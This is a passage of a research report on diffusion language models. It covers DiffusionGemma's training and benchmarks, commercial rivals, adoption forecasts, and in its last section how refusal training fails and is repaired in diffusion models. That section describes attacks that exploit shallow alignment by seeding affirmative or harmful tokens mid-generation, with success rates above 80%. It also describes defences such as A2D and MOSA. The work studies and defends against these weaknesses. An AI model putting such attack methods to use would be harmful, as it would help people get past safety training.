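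Sudoku is a natural test of the same ability, since every cell constrains the others. As released, DiffusionGemma solved none of the puzzles. After Google trained a small set of added weights on Sudoku, the model solved 84% and needed about 11 passes instead of 41. Google did not train Gemma 4 on the same puzzles for comparison, so the result can't show how much the order of writing helped.

### How Google trained DiffusionGemma

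Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag). Google converted it in two stages from the finished version of Gemma 4, which already followed instructions and reasoned before answering.

In the first stage, the software damaged each canvas with a random amount of uniform noise, and the network learned to restore it from the clean text before it:

Loss = −Σ log p(true token at i | noisy canvas, previous predictions, earlier text)

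The sum runs over all 256 positions. Test scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Reasoning started lower than short answers but improved faster.

After this stage the model wrote well with up to 192 steps per canvas and badly with 48. It would begin a valid argument and then repeat the same few tokens. Repetition is easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed and the stopping rule ended the process early. A low step count could therefore indicate failure as well as efficiency.

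The second stage trained for quality and speed together. The model wrote answers slowly, with many denoising steps, and the software scored them. Training then raised the expected score while teaching the model to reach its slow-mode quality in fewer steps. As the model became more certain, the stopping rule ended denoising sooner, so later training examples came from ever shorter runs. The average score on two science and coding tests rose by 10 points, and tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. Further training kept making the model faster even after the scores levelled off.

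Answers also became almost half as long. Reinforcement learning often makes autoregressive models' answers longer, because the models learn to score higher by reasoning for longer. Google acknowledges that DiffusionGemma gives up some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning without exact probabilities

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning for a language model changes the weights in proportion to

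A × ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

A is how far an answer scored above or below the average, and the gradient ∇ gives which way to change the weights to make that answer more likely. An autoregressive model computes log p exactly in one pass, as a sum over tokens. Many methods also divide the answer's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones to keep each update small.

For a diffusion model, developers can usually calculate only a lower bound on the probability of an answer. Raising the bound may make the answer more likely, or it may only bring the bound closer to an unchanged probability. The estimates are also noisy, because each depends on which tokens the software happened to damage. Small errors add up in long answers. If the estimated log probability of a 1,000-token answer is off by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the ratio of new to old probability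 is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

One solution is to train on the denoising path instead of the answer. The software records every step, and the probability of each choice is known. But training then has to revisit every step, about 12 per canvas for DiffusionGemma, whereas an autoregressive model needs one pass for the whole answer. This method also credits a single path when many others would have produced the same text. The exact scoring that Wang and colleagues used avoids the bound, but it needs a pass for every token. Uno avoids the problem because its developers apply reinforcement learning only to the autoregressive weights.

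Continuous diffusion may offer another way to train on rewards. Dieleman argues that models distilled to very few steps are easier to fine-tune on rewards. If the calculation from noise to text is short and smooth, developers can work out directly how each weight affects the reward, without needing a probability. This works only if the reward is smooth too. Pass-or-fail rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, are not smooth, and they are common in training for code and mathematics.

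DiffusionGemma's 10-point gain shows that reinforcement learning can be useful for a diffusion model, but not that a diffusion model gains as much from a given amount of it as an autoregressive model does. That comparison matters to anyone trying to build a frontier diffusion model, because much of current models' ability comes from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

### DiffusionGemma and its parent

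DiffusionGemma scored below Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks that Google reported with reasoning switched on. The table gives the scores for eight of them, in percent. The Tau2 tests measure how well a model acts as a customer-service agent that uses tools and talks to a simulated customer.

| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, writing autoregressively | DiffusionGemma, writing by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
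| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tau2 Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 76.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 |

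The middle and last columns use the same converted weights, so the difference between them reflects the effect of generating text by diffusion. The difference between the first two columns reflects the effect of the conversion training. On AIME, the model lost 19.2 points in total, and switching back to autoregressive generation recovered 15.1 of them. On the three agent tests, it lost an average of 12.0 points and recovered only 4.2. Most of the loss in mathematics therefore came from diffusion generation, while most of the loss on agent tasks came from the conversion training. That training may have included too little agent work, which would be easier to fix. The split is approximate, because the model also wrote about 30% more tokens per answer when generating autoregressively.

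Google attributes the gap to a short first stage, a second stage that favoured speed, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4 that may not suit diffusion. Google also reports that the model occasionally stutters, writing "the the the", and attributes this to the small number of denoising steps. In tasks with images, the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning. As a result, it scored lower on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, with reasoning (54.3%) than without (66.0%). Google noticed this fault too late to fix it before release.

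*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says the model can handle long contexts, but its benchmark table includes no long-context test. Errors in one canvas become permanent input to the next, so the model could do worse on long tasks than these mostly short tests suggest.

### Other open models

Google also tested two open rivals, LLaDA 2.1 Flash with 100 billion parameters and Nemotron Diffusion with 14 billion. LLaDA scored higher than DiffusionGemma on AIME (80.0% against 69.1%), slightly lower on GPQA Diamond (68.7% against 73.2%), and much lower on LiveCodeBench (39.4% against 69.1%).

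Some of LLaDA's other results are hard to believe. It solved 80% of AIME problems but only 45% of the easier problems in GSM8K, and it scored 6.8% on MGSM, which has problems similar to GSM8K's in several languages. A mismatch in answer format or settings probably caused the low scores. Google also ran the model in the faster of its two modes. LLaDA's developers might well get better scores.

Nemotron Diffusion scored 40.0% on AIME, 47.0% on GPQA Diamond and 28.6% on LiveCodeBench. It generated 941 tokens per answer, so the fairer comparison is with DiffusionGemma without reasoning, which generated 829 and scored 50.8%, 64.6% and 60.6%. DiffusionGemma still leads, but it has nearly twice as many parameters in total. Google tested Nemotron in its pure diffusion mode, not the self-speculative mode that NVIDIA recommends for small loads.

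iLLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA, is a more direct test of diffusion training because it has no autoregressive parent. Its developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many as the original. By the six-operations rule, that took about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the 10²⁶ assumed earlier for a frontier model.

Continuous diffusion models have reached the same size. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* introduced Sigma in October 2026, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma is competitive with discrete diffusion and autoregressive baselines on standard mathematics and coding tests, and after fine-tuning it is also competitive on AIME. Its quality declines gradually as the number of steps falls, which supports Dieleman's case for the continuous approach. But Sigma, too, started from autoregressive weights, so its abilities do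 not come from diffusion alone.

### Mercury and the distance to the frontier

Commercial releases began in February 2025, when Inception launched the first Mercury. Google showed Gemini Diffusion that May. According to The Decoder, it performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, and Google said nothing more about it for months.

In February 2026, Inception followed with Mercury 2, its first model to reason before answering. The table compares Mercury 2's launch scores, which The Decoder published, with those of two autoregressive models that also reasoned.

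| | Mercury 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 67 | 90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67 | 62 | 91 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 38 | 43 | 51 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71 | 54 | 78 |
| AIME | 91 | 84 | 78 |
| TAU (agent tasks) | 53 | 55 | 80 |

On agent tasks, Mercury 2 scored about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 points below Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was itself a fast, cheaper model, so the flagship models of the time were probably even further ahead. Mercury 2 got its best result on AIME, a test of short, self-contained problems.

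In Google's tests, Mercury 2 at high reasoning effort beat Gemma 4 on AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces but trailed it by 7 points on GPQA Diamond. Mercury 2 scored 98% on HumanEval, a public test of simple programming, but 79% on Natural2Code, a private Google test on which DiffusionGemma scored 94%. Familiarity with public test problems could explain part of that drop, though the Gemma models may be better suited to a test their developer wrote.

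Inception released Mercury 2.5 on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Mercury 2.5* called it the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, and compared it with low-cost models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Outside testing broadly supports that comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives it 12 points on an index of ten tests, including agent work and reasoning over long documents. The median for models in its price range was 13, and it ranked 91st of 175.

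Mercury 3, released on 19 October 2026, is a considerable advance. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the current fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that it also beats GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Mercury 3 accepts up to a million tokens of input, compared with 128,000 for Mercury 2, although window size is a poor measure of how well a model reasons over its input.

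There is little evidence that Mercury 3 can compete with larger models. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, tested it on 50 navigation tasks on live websites. Mercury 3 completed 50%, which TinyFish describes as significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, a model it counts as frontier. With only 50 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%, and TinyFish gave no figure for the OpenAI model. Inception's own comparisons are with fast models, though it would have good reason to advertise Mercury 3 beating the flagships if it could.

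Since 2025, the best diffusion models have kept pace with the large laboratories' cheapest models. Those models have improved quickly, so keeping pace is an achievement, but the published comparisons don't show the gap to the flagship models closing. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, which predates Mercury 2.5, ranks Mercury 2 as the fastest model listed and Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the leaders on intelligence.

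Inception draws a more hopeful conclusion from Mercury 3, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1 and scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks. The company argues that the scaling laws behind autoregressive models hold for diffusion too. In *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, Hiner (2026) suggests that diffusion models could match frontier models within a year. The results show that diffusion models keep improving well beyond the size of Mercury 1. But Inception changed more than size between versions. For example, it added reasoning with Mercury 2 and used customers' failure cases to focus the training of Mercury 2.5. Establishing a scaling law would require a series of models that differ only in compute.

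### What conversion can and cannot show

The best open diffusion models are poor evidence about whether diffusion can produce leading models, because they got most of their ability from autoregressive training. DiffusionGemma, for example, was built from Gemma 4, which acquired its knowledge and reasoning that way. It shows that a diffusion model can keep most of that ability after a modest amount of further training, but not whether diffusion training could have produced the ability in the first place.

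A converted model also starts behind its parent, because the developer can release or improve the parent while the conversion is under way. To overtake the parent, the converted model would have to gain more from the extra training than it loses by changing method. Google's explanation for the gap implies that longer training would narrow it. But the parent would probably improve too with the same extra training, so a fair test has to give both models that training.

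Speed could in principle make up for lower quality. In the time Gemma 4 takes to write one average answer with its drafter, DiffusionGemma could write about nine and choose among them. But an autoregressive model can also write nine answers in one batch, which takes little longer than writing one if the processor is otherwise idle. Diffusion has a clearer advantage in a single long line of reasoning, where each part depends on the last and batching can't help. DiffusionGemma doesn't use this advantage, because its training made its reasoning shorter.

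Models trained from scratch would be better evidence, but the openly documented ones are small. LLaDA and iLLaDA have 8 billion parameters, and von Rütte and colleagues' largest model has 10 billion. Mercury 3 is probably much larger, but Inception has not published its size or said in its launch announcement whether training began with autoregressive weights. If Inception trained it from scratch, Mercury 3 would be the strongest sign so far that diffusion training can build a model's abilities as well as preserve existing ones.

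Conversion matters more for how much a frontier laboratory would have to spend to try diffusion. A laboratory with a finished flagship model could convert it to diffusion without repeating the original training, and the result would count as a frontier diffusion model if it ranked high enough. At present, a loss like DiffusionGemma's 12 points on agent tasks would make it difficult to rank that high.

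## Estimating the chance of frontier adoption

Diffusion models already draft text for large autoregressive models, and there is a little under an even chance that a leading laboratory will sell a diffusion model as a fast service by the end of 2028. A model that generates text by diffusion is much less likely to rank among the five best. The probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates unless a source is named. They use the earlier adoption tests, but with the same two dates for every level.

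| Adoption level | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | already met | already met |
| Fast product tier | 45% (25–65%) | 65% (45–80%) |
| One frontier model | 4% (1–8%) | 11% (4–18%) |
| Most frontier models | under 1% | 4% (1–10%) |

The case for a fast product tier depends mostly on Google. Brendan O'Donoghue, a research director at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in summer 2026 that Google had already put text diffusion models into some on-device products, mainly because they respond quickly. He also said they use less of a phone's battery because the chip is active for less time. He gave no measurements, and a simple count of operations would suggest they use more. On-device models don't meet the test, which requires a supported service with a price list, but they show that Google is willing to ship the technology.

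There is also demand for such a service. Inception reported in September that usage had grown more than tenfold since Mercury 2 launched, and Mercury 3's early customers use it for voice support, tutoring and live search. The estimate stays below 50% for 2028 because diffusion costs more on busy servers and a laboratory can also sell a fast tier using an autoregressive model with a good drafter.

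### Four steps to a frontier model

Frontier models will write by diffusion only if four steps succeed: a leading laboratory builds a diffusion model at full scale, the model is good enough, it runs faster than improved autoregressive models, and the laboratory makes it the default. Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The last column shows how the 11% estimate for 2031 would change if only that step's probability moved to the bottom or top of its range.

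| Step | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 | Result for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory trains or converts a model the size of its flagship | 45% (25–65%) | 65% (45–80%) | 7–13% |
| Quality matches at an acceptable cost | 35% (15–55%) | 50% (25–70%) | 5–15% |
| The speed gain survives better speculative decoding | 50% (30–70%) | 50% (30–70%) | 6–15% |
| The laboratory deploys it as its best model | 50% (30–70%) | 65% (45–80%) | 7–13% |

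The products are

2028: 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.04

2031: 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.65 ≈ 0.11

The result for 2031 ranges from 1.5%, with all four steps at the bottom of their ranges, to 31%, with all four at the top. The four steps are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, the likely range is about 4–18%.

Laboratories can try diffusion with fairly little training by converting an existing autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma took less than 10% of its parent's training tokens. One trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on the transformer because laboratories were unlikely to devote a large training run to a new architecture. That argument is weaker for conversion, which requires a much smaller run.

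O'Donoghue nevertheless said money was the main obstacle to building a diffusion model with trillions of parameters. He also said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI was not pursuing diffusion, because diffusion would need more chips to serve the same number of requests. His claim about OpenAI is second-hand information about a rival, but the reason he gave is plausible. Google's own software is closely tuned to autoregressive models, and a lab that wanted to optimise for diffusion would have to redo its scaling laws and reinforcement learning software.

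Of the steps in this estimate, quality affects the result most. O'Donoghue puts the quality gap between DiffusionGemma and its parent at about 10%, and guesses that it would nearly vanish if both kinds of model were trained from scratch on the same tokens. The studies of training compute suggest otherwise, because diffusion models needed 3 to 32 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss, although the gaps on benchmarks were smaller.

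O'Donoghue also expects reinforcement learning to work well with diffusion models. In his experience, a diffusion model's answers to the same prompt differ more from each other, so at least one is more likely to earn a reward. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, 64 independent attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. If the attempts are so alike that they amount to only 16 independent ones, the chance is 28%. He gave no figures for the size of this difference in practice, and DiffusionGemma's sampler gives up some variety by sharpening its predictions.

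The speed gain has an even chance at both dates because drafters keep improving while new chips increasingly suit diffusion. O'Donoghue suggests that a sampler needing half as many passes would probably close the remaining gap in throughput. That looks too optimistic for DiffusionGemma on a fully loaded chip, because even with that sampler it would need about six denoising passes and one caching pass over every position, or roughly seven times its parent's computation per token.

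A laboratory with a good diffusion flagship might still keep an autoregressive model as the default, especially if it is short of chips. It might also combine the two. O'Donoghue described experiments at Google in which a model uses diffusion for reasoning, which takes up most of the waiting time, and then writes its answer autoregressively. Such a model would fail the adoption test because its answer is autoregressive, but it would still matter to anyone who monitors written reasoning, because its whole chain of thought would come from denoising. Counting these hybrids might add three percentage points to the 11%.

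Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a result if the forecaster ignores that early success makes later success more likely. A laboratory that converts its flagship will probably have seen good results on smaller models first. The quality estimates allow for this and are well above what DiffusionGemma's 12-point loss on agent tests alone would suggest.

### Comparison with the base rate

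Judging by the record of earlier challengers, diffusion has a 1 in 5 chance of eventually replacing autoregression. If a successful challenger had a 40% chance of taking over by the end of 2031, this base rate would imply an 8% chance that diffusion reaches the highest adoption level by then.

The four steps imply a lower chance than the base rate, about 3%. If one frontier model has generated text by diffusion by then, there is perhaps a 1 in 4 chance that at least three of the five best models do so on the final day. Rivals could copy a success quickly by converting their own models, but the first success might not come until 2030 or 2031. The base rate comes from only three cases, so it gets a quarter of the weight, and the combined estimate is 4%.

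The base rate also implied a 3 in 5 chance that diffusion would merge into autoregressive systems. This has already partly happened, with diffusion models used as drafting aids in autoregressive systems.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published a probability of frontier adoption, and most of the people who have made forecasts work on diffusion models. Stefano Ermon, the chief executive of Inception, is the most confident. He appeared on The Information Bottleneck's *Diffusion LLM & Why the Future of AI Won't Be Autoregressive* (2026), and told The TWIML AI Podcast that diffusion models "scale better than autoregressive models" because they are faster and cheaper to serve. That is true for a single request, but measurements under full load show the reverse for DiffusionGemma. Ermon's company sells diffusion models, and he has not said when he expects them to lead.

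In *Diffusion models challenge GPT as next-generation AI emerges*, Brodsky quotes Benjamin Hoover, a research engineer at IBM, who said soon after the first Mercury came out in early 2025 that it was "just a matter of two or three years" before most people started switching. Hoover was impressed by Mercury's speed and expected diffusion to save energy, eventually on analogue chips. His forecast implies a switch between early 2027 and early 2028. It will probably turn out wrong, because no diffusion model is near the frontier yet.

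Hiner suggests that diffusion could match frontier models within a year, a similarly short deadline. But he is extrapolating from one company's progress against small, fast models, and he leaves open whether diffusion will stay a niche technology for real-time uses.

Google DeepMind's researchers are more cautious, although their employer has an interest in both kinds of model. When O'Donoghue started working on text diffusion in about 2023, he expected it to replace autoregression entirely, which he now calls "maybe naive in hindsight". He still thinks diffusion has more potential because it can correct itself and use later text, but he expects the two methods to coexist for now. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the newest continuous models will displace the status quo. He expects them to gain ground, and thinks diffusion's more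 efficient use of data may matter more in the longer term. He adds that the outcome depends partly on how many people believe in a method and work on it.

Dimitri von Rütte, who led the 510-run study of noise types, goes further and predicts that diffusion models will have a lower loss floor, meaning that with enough compute they would predict text better than any autoregressive model could. He argues that a fixed left-to-right order makes some problems needlessly hard. Addition is easier from right to left because the carries move that way, and filling the first cell of a Sudoku can require solving the whole puzzle. He concedes that reasoning models can work out such answers before writing them, and he calls the evidence preliminary. He researches diffusion, so he has a professional stake in the answer.

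The chain rule works in any order, so a perfect model would reach the same loss whichever order it used. A lower floor would have to come from what real networks can learn. If both kinds of model had a floor of 1.5, the fits for 16-token blocks would put the autoregressive model's loss about 0.07 lower at 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the diffusion floor by 0.07 would erase that lead, if nothing else changed. The experiments barely constrain even a shared floor, so they can't detect a difference that small. Von Rütte's prediction is possible but untested, and it is one reason the range for quality in 2031 extends to 70%.

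Forecasting platforms add little evidence. In mid-May, Polymarket traders put the chance that a diffusion model would reach first place on Arena by the end of 2026 at 5%. That is higher than the 4% given above for an easier outcome with a deadline two years later. But small markets like this one often overprice unlikely events, because a trader who thought the true chance was close to zero would have had to tie up 95 cents for seven months to earn 5 cents.

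Most other questions are about the network architecture, so a switch to diffusion that kept the transformer would not affect how they resolve. The 65 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) gave a 90% chance for December 2025. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* gave 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030, but had only four traders. Even Manifold's 27% for a major new architecture mainly reflects expectations about alternatives other than diffusion, since the traders who explained their bets cited hybrids of transformers and state-space models.

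### What could make the estimates wrong

A leading laboratory may already have secretly converted a large model to diffusion. It may equally have tried and given up without saying so, since companies rarely publish failures. This secrecy makes the estimate more uncertain but doesn't clearly raise or lower it. If one in ten diffusion flagships stayed undisclosed, the chance of one that outsiders could confirm by the end of 2031 would be 10% instead of 11%.

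AI systems that do research could make any change happen sooner. According to Hiner, Inception had groups of Mercury 3 agents work on making the model faster, and they raised its speed by 16% beyond what the staff had achieved. O'Donoghue thinks diffusion could suit this work particularly well, because a model that writes code ten times faster returns each result sooner. If AI doubled the pace of research from now on, the two years to the end of 2028 would bring four years' progress, and the estimated chance of frontier adoption by then would rise from 4% to about 9%. The same systems would also improve drafters and other autoregressive methods, which is a reason not to raise the estimate further.

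Hardware could shift the estimate in either direction. O'Donoghue argues that arithmetic capacity is cheaper and physically easier to add to a chip than bandwidth, so ordinary processors will suit diffusion better with each generation. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq are instead building chips that run autoregressive models quickly. He calls these "a hardware solution for an algorithmic problem", but customers may buy them anyway. If such chips became cheap and common, autoregressive models would leave less arithmetic capacity idle for diffusion to use. The chance that diffusion's speed gain survives might then fall to 30%, and the estimate for 2031 to 6%. If bandwidth instead falls further behind arithmetic capacity and the chance rises to 70%, the estimate becomes 15%.

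Other improvements that keep left-to-right writing would compete with diffusion for researchers and training runs. They include hybrids with state-space layers, and recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Dubach expects developers to ship whatever fits the hardware, with the transformer as one component among several. If one of these methods produced a large gain, the chance that any laboratory builds a diffusion flagship could fall to 45%, which would lower the 2031 estimate to 7%.

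A shortage of text would matter less, because frontier developers have cheaper remedies than switching to diffusion. A severe shortage might raise the chance of frontier adoption by about one percentage point.

### Signs to watch

The table shows how much particular events should change the 11% estimate for one frontier model by the end of 2031. The updates are in odds. An 11% probability is about 1 to 8, so an event that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 8, or 20%.

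| Sign and threshold | Change in odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five leading developers documents a diffusion version of its flagship that scores within 2 points of the original, including on agent tests | × 4 | 33% |
| A documented diffusion model enters Arena's top ten for text by the end of 2027 | × 3 | 27% |
| With 64 or more simultaneous requests, a diffusion model writes at least 1.5 times as fast as an equally capable autoregressive model with its best drafter | × 2 | 20% |
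| A study at 10²² operations or more, with exact scoring and blocks of at least 32 tokens, finds a compute multiple below 2 | × 2 | 20% |
| One of the five developers sells a supported diffusion service by the end of 2027 | × 1.5 | 16% |
| The same kind of scaling study finds a multiple above 10 | × 2/3 | 8% |
| By the end of 2027, none of the five has released a diffusion model larger than DiffusionGemma | × 2/3 | 8% |
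| With exact drafting, an autoregressive model comes within a factor of 1.5 of an equally capable diffusion model's speed on single requests | × 1/2 | 6% |

The largest update, to 33%, is consistent with the four-step estimate. If a laboratory had already built a diffusion flagship of matching quality, only the speed and deployment steps would remain, and their combined probability is also about 33% (0.50 × 0.65). Several of the signs overlap, so their effects should not simply be multiplied. For example, a successful flagship conversion would probably also enter Arena's top ten, so the top-ten entry would add little further evidence.

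Some likely events should barely change the estimate. Inception will probably release a larger Mercury that beats the next generation of small, fast models, but the estimate already accounts for such progress. Another record for tokens per second on a single request would also matter little, because diffusion's advantage there is well established. A scaling study would be more informative, and it wouldn't require a commitment from a frontier laboratory. Training runs of 10²² operations would each use about a hundred times as much compute as the largest run in the fits by Wang and colleagues, but only a ten-thousandth of the compute assumed for a frontier model.

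## Checking refusal training and behavioural evaluations

Diffusion language models already have enough users for their safety to matter, whether or not they reach the frontier. Google's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, the model card for DiffusionGemma, lists almost 2 million downloads in one month. Tests that score a model's final output work on diffusion models with few changes. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, needs more adaptation because it relies on the order in which autoregressive models write.

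### Why refusals depend on the first tokens

Developers train models to refuse by pairing harmful requests with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Most of these replies start similarly. Once an autoregressive model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is easy to predict even without safety training, so the training mainly has to change the first few tokens. Researchers call this shallow alignment. It usually works, because an autoregressive model always writes the opening first and everything later depends on it. But the model learns little about how to stop once it has started a harmful reply.

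Researchers measure the depth of alignment by going through a harmful reply token by token and comparing the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its untrained base. The measure is the KL divergence:

D = Σ p_trained(v) × log [ p_trained(v) / p_base(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is 0 when the two models agree. If the trained model gives "sorry" 90% and the base model gives it 10%, with one alternative word, D is about 1.8.

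In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to LLaDA on 150 harmful requests. They revealed the tokens from left to right, in order of confidence, and at random. In all three orders, D was high in the first steps and then fell quickly. LLaDA's refusal training therefore affects the tokens the model writes first, wherever they appear in the reply. If part of a harmful answer is already in place, the training has barely prepared the model to refuse. Attacks designed for diffusion models exploit this, and one succeeded more than 80% of the time against both LLaDA and Dream.

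Ordinary requests rarely expose the weakness, because these models tend to write from left to right. Xie, Song and Luo (*Where to Start Alignment?*, 2026) had LLaDA write 128-token replies in 32 steps, and the average position of newly revealed tokens rose almost linearly over those steps. Dream showed the same tendency. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Beyond Token Positions*, 2026) found that typical refusal words appear mostly in the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the reply. Both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the plain requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful questions.

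Wang and colleagues separated the effect of timing from that of position by placing a short refusal at different points in the blank reply before denoising began. The base version of LLaDA, which has no safety training, normally gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests. This fell to 8% with the refusal at the start of the reply, 35% with it a quarter of the way in, and 42% with it three quarters of the way in. A refusal placed before denoising therefore helped at each of these positions, but most at the start. In a separate test, fixing a single refusal word in place after the eighth denoising step made little difference to the base models.

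Xie and colleagues concluded instead that the middle of the reply matters more than the opening. But they tested the two positions with different phrases, so their result mixes the effects of position and wording. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase everywhere, so theirs is the cleaner test of position.

### When denoising suppresses unsafe text

Repeated denoising can filter out some harmful text. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack developed for autoregressive models on LLaDA 1.5, an updated LLaDA. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% in an earlier study of the autoregressive Llama 3 8B. LLaDA 1.5 often produced agreeable words such as "Sure" in the early steps, then replaced them with a refusal.

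He and colleagues sampled the model's predictions repeatedly at each step and measured the share that contained no refusal phrase. This share fell as denoising went on. To explain the fall, they assume that each step multiplies the chance of an unsafe reply by some factor α below 1:

final chance ≤ starting chance × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ

If every α were 0.9, twenty steps would reduce a 60% chance to about 7%. But the assumption doesn't always hold, since the unsafe share stayed high throughout under one of the attacks they tested. Their measure also relies on matching set phrases, so a harmful reply can count as safe if it contains a refusal phrase anywhere.

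Other evidence suggests that refusals can also fade. Wang and colleagues found refusal words among LLaDA's top predictions in 98% of unsafe replies, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4%. The words stayed likely for about 7 steps in a row in unsafe replies, compared with 21 in safe ones. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) used LLaDA's internal activity to track tokens that looked risky when the sampler accepted them. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens still looked risky 32 steps later.

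These findings are compatible if denoising can filter out predictions but not tokens the sampler has already kept. An early "Sure" can still disappear if the sampler hasn't kept it, but a plain masked model can't change a token after keeping it. Lower success rates for older attacks are weak evidence of safety, because attackers can adapt to diffusion models.

### Training for any position and step

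Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains a model to stop wherever harmful text appears. During training, A2D masks a random share of each reply and the model fills in the blanks, as in ordinary masked diffusion. If the reply is harmless or a refusal, the correct answers are the original tokens. If it is harmful, the correct answer at every blank is the end-of-text token. The masking rate varies across nearly its whole range, so the model is trained to stop at every stage of generating a reply.

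They added this training to LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, using a dataset of 30,000 examples. Across plain requests and four kinds of attack, the average share of harmful replies fell from 60% to 7% for LLaDA, from 58% to 9% for LLaDA 1.5 and from 40% to 3% for Dream. With additional standard refusal training instead, LLaDA's share was 52%. A2D also worked in all five writing orders they tried, including right to left and random. LLaDA's average mathematics score fell by less than a point, and its coding score rose slightly.

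The effect on harmless requests is less certain. The A2D models refused nothing in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. But on 70 similar long prompts, LLaDA's answer rate fell from 56% to 47% after the training, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 46% to 54%. A model that refuses with an end marker also gives the user no explanation, so a product would have to add one.

Xie and colleagues train only the middle of the reply, which they define as tokens 20 to 60. Their method, MOSA, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

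R = maxₖ log p(safe sentence at position k) − maxₖ log p(harmful sentence at position k)

The software tries every position k in that window and takes the best fit for each sentence. Each safe sentence includes an end marker, so a reply that begins badly should stay short. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two processors.

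Training the middle of the reply cut the average share of harmful replies from 74% to 8% across eight attacks using HarmBench questions. The same training aimed at the opening cut it only to 30%. This supports training the middle even if the opening has more influence, since the two approaches could complement each other. Training the middle was less effective against requests that disguise their purpose, and it sometimes made the rest of a reply incoherent.

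Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found that an affirmative token at an intermediate step can steer the remaining steps towards harm, even in a safety-trained model. They train the model to recover instead of stopping, by starting from half-finished replies that contain such tokens and rewarding it for turning them into safe ones. They report that this greatly reduces the weakness with little effect on other tasks, and that it also helps against conventional attacks.

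### Intervening during denoising

Developers can also change the sampler without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues' method, RAEC, preserves refusals that would otherwise fade. It monitors the opening positions during the early steps. If refusal words are likely enough for three steps in a row, and clearly more likely than words of agreement, the sampler fixes a refusal word in place.

Lee and colleagues combine steering, which adjusts the network's internal activity during denoising, with a second attempt at the reply. A small classifier checks the first 32-token block. If the block looks unsafe, the software masks the block again and masks 80% of the prompt, and the model rewrites the masked text. Masking the prompt weakens any hostile instructions in it, but if the classifier is wrong, it could also remove details an honest user needs.

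The table shows the share of harmful replies on HarmBench questions, averaged over each study's own tests.

| Method | What changes | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | weights | 60% → 7% | 40% → 3% |
| MOSA | weights | 74% → 8% | not tested |
| RAEC | sampler | 35% → 29% | 18% → 9% |
| Steering and remasking | sampler and internal activity | 50% → 25% | 21% → 19% |

The studies used different attacks and judges, so the rows can't be ranked reliably, but retraining reduced harmful replies far more than the sampler changes did. Even with steering and remasking, LLaDA gave harmful replies 64% of the time under the attack designed for diffusion models.

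These results all come from masked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens instead of blanks, so a developer could probably adapt A2D by making the end marker the training target at every position of a corrupted harmful response. RAEC would need a larger change, because inserting a refusal word only works if later steps can't replace it.

### What a converted model inherits

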